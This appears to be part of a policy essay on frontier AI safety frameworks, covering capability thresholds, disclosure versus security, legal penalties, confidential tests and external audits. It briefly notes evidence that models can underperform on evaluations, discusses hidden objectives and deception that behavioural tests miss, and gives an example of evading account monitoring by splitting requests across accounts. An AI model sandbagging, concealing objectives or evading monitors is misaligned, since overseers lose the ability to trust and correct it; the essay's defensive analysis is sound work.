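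Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) explains that a developer could structure its training to stay under such a limit, then give the model new abilities through further training that needs little compute.

There is good evidence that models can underperform, but much less evidence that companies have deliberately gamed the tests in their own frameworks. De Mooy's argument about compute, for example, is based on incentives, not a known case. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because outsiders would struggle to detect this kind of gaming.

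Vague thresholds are at least as easy to exploit, because the company can choose its evidence after seeing the results. Suppose it has five tests, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the company can choose which test to rely on, it has about a 67% chance of finding one that clears the model. Requiring the model to pass all five reduces the chance of wrongly clearing it to about one in 3,000. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real tests tend to miss the same problems. Even so, a company can make gaming much harder by committing to several tests in advance and keeping the questions secret from the people who train the model.

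### Whether published detail helps attackers

Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can publish general details about a model's risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. They say specific vulnerabilities need more care and should be disclosed first to the people who can fix them. They also point to computer security, where keeping flaws secret has worked much less well than fixing them.

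Raman and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difference between publishing information about a danger and publishing the means to cause it. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues made simple changes to a model for discovering medicines. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which the researchers predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Publishing that result helps the public and regulators understand the danger, but publishing a list of the molecules could help someone make a weapon. Publishing a capability threshold is usually much more like publishing the result than publishing the list.

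Details about safeguards can help an attacker. If a company announced that it reviews any account with five suspicious requests in a day, an attacker with ten accounts could send four from each, or 40 a day, without triggering a review. The company should keep the five-request limit private, but it can still publish how well its monitoring has to work.

The concern about attackers rests mainly on comparisons with computer security, since no publicly known attack appears to have relied on the text of a safety framework. Companies therefore have a good case for hiding the rules that trigger monitoring, but a poor one for hiding their deadlines or the names of the people who decide. Trade secrets do not justify much more secrecy either. Bommasani and colleagues note that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive information to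 the government in confidence.

### Whether legal penalties encourage vague drafting

California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how ambiguous wording can help a company accused of a breach. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

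The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required at that level, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI rejected this interpretation but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI held that those safeguards applied only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy. A sentence stating whether both conditions had to be met would have largely settled the argument, though it might also have left OpenAI with no defence.

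OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, months before California enacted SB 53, so the case doesn't show that the law caused the ambiguity. Google DeepMind and xAI also removed specific commitments in 2025, before the law took effect. Since then, xAI has dropped its numerical acceptance criteria, but OpenAI has published a compliance document with numbered risk tiers and a lower severity threshold than the one in its main policy. The evidence on whether legal duties make frameworks vaguer is therefore mixed.

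Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague without abandoning penalties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "safe harbor" rules under which a company can receive a reduced penalty, or none, if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith violations could be excluded. A company that missed a promised quarterly test could then admit it and run the test at less legal risk, so promising quarterly tests would be safer. SB 53 has a narrower protection. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, it excuses reasonable, good-faith statements about catastrophic risk, which is different from excusing a missed deadline.

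Another option is to interpret ambiguous clauses against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies. Vague wording would then increase a company's legal risk. Combined with a safe harbour, this would give companies good reason to write clearly and report their own mistakes.

### "Good, not perfect" thresholds

Raman and colleagues think companies should set "good, not perfect" thresholds now and err on the side of safety, because waiting for reliable data could mean waiting until after a disaster. They want thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed one.

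When interpreting a study of uplift, a developer can compare either the average result or the upper end of the confidence interval with its threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend collecting a larger sample. For example, if a company's threshold were a doubling of novices' success, the estimate of 1.4 from Hong and colleagues' trial would be below it, but the upper end of the interval, 2.62, would be above it. The company would need a trial of about 480 people to bring the upper end below 2, assuming the estimate stayed at 1.4.

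Using the upper end of the interval makes uncertainty count against the company. A small, cheap study produces a wide interval, so it rarely clears a model. If the company used only the average, it would have less reason to pay for a larger study, because a small one might clear the model by luck.

The other recommendation is a wide safety margin for models whose weights a company intends to publish. Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for dangerous abilities well below human expert level, perhaps halfway between novice and expert. If novices scored 20% on a set of tasks and experts scored 80%, the company would not publish the weights of a model that scored above 50%. This rule is easy to apply, but a model halfway up the scale is not necessarily half as dangerous. The tasks it still fails could be the most important ones for building a weapon, or they could be irrelevant.

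Their recommended thresholds are less exact than these methods. For CBRN weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources, and they define "substantial" only as more than detectable. Their example for misinformation leaves the percentages blank for others to fill in. They also doubt that companies should fill them in alone, and cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds. Almost 97% thought it was technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crossed a threshold.

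### Public thresholds with confidential tests

Export controls are a precedent for combining clear rules with secret tests. De Mooy explains that for decades the US government published technical limits, such as encryption key lengths and computer performance figures, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could still work out whether the rules applied to them. She proposes the same approach for the government's review of AI models, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will need review.

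A company could divide its safety framework in a similar way.

| Publish | Keep confidential |
|---|---|
| The dangerous ability, such as taking control of a company network | The design of the practice networks |
| The success rate that counts as crossing the threshold, and the number of attempts | The exact tasks and their solutions |
| The share of determined attackers that safeguards must stop | The activity that triggers a review of an account |
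| What stops after a crossing, how soon and who decides | Weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed |

This would protect most of the information that could help an attacker, and secret tasks would also be harder to train for. But the comparison with export controls is imperfect, because anyone can look up the length of an encryption key, whereas a success rate depends on how hard the test is. A company with a public limit of 10% could keep a model under it by quietly making the practice networks harder to break into. Outsiders would need access to the networks to check that their difficulty had not changed.

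### Firm outcomes with adjustable methods

Some companies already set outcome requirements for weight security, and such requirements could cover other safeguards. They deal with much of the problem of obsolescence, because a company can replace a filter without amending its framework.

More specific frameworks work only for results that someone can test. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that such tests suit claims that can be broken into separate, checkable parts but are much less reliable for showing that a model has no hidden objectives. The paper considers Singapore's AI Verify the best existing model for verification because it turns principles into specific tests and questionnaires. Even AI Verify doesn't resolve claims about deception and hidden objectives.

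Companies can commit to outcomes for misuse and leave the methods open. For misalignment, a promise that a model "will not deceive its developers" would be firm but nearly impossible to verify, so a company would do better to commit to some methods, such as limiting which systems the model can reach and monitoring everything it does there. If researchers found a reliable way to detect hidden objectives, the company could commit to outcomes instead.

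### Audits in place of public detail

An auditor with access to confidential material could check commitments that the public cannot. According to Bommasani and colleagues, outside assessment is independent, can draw on thousands of people, and involves people with more varied backgrounds than a company's staff. A single appointed auditor can offer only independence. To gain the other two advantages, companies would have to let many researchers examine their models, but their terms of service often prohibit safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this work.

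Most of the audits companies have promised are narrow. G42 committed to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. In Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised outside checks of its security controls, but not of its compliance with the framework as a whole. None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

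The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no standardised external audits of compliance with these frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls self-reporting the only form of accountability for voluntary commitments. This claim is too strong for companies covered by SB 53, but California still depends heavily on what those companies disclose.

Building anything better will take time. ARI argues that no private market for independent assurance exists yet, so the government should provide it first and gradually hand it over to approved firms. Auditors would also need more access than most outside evaluators have now. *Position* finds that governments increasingly expect assurances that would require evidence from inside a model, while independent verifiers can usually test only its behaviour.

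A company can have its secret test questions and monitoring rules audited instead of publishing them, but it still has to write the rules down so that the auditor can check them. The limits themselves should stay public, because everyone exposed to the risk needs to know them to debate whether they are right. An auditor can confirm that a company halted when a model reached a 10% success rate, but shouldn't be the one to decide whether 10% was too high.
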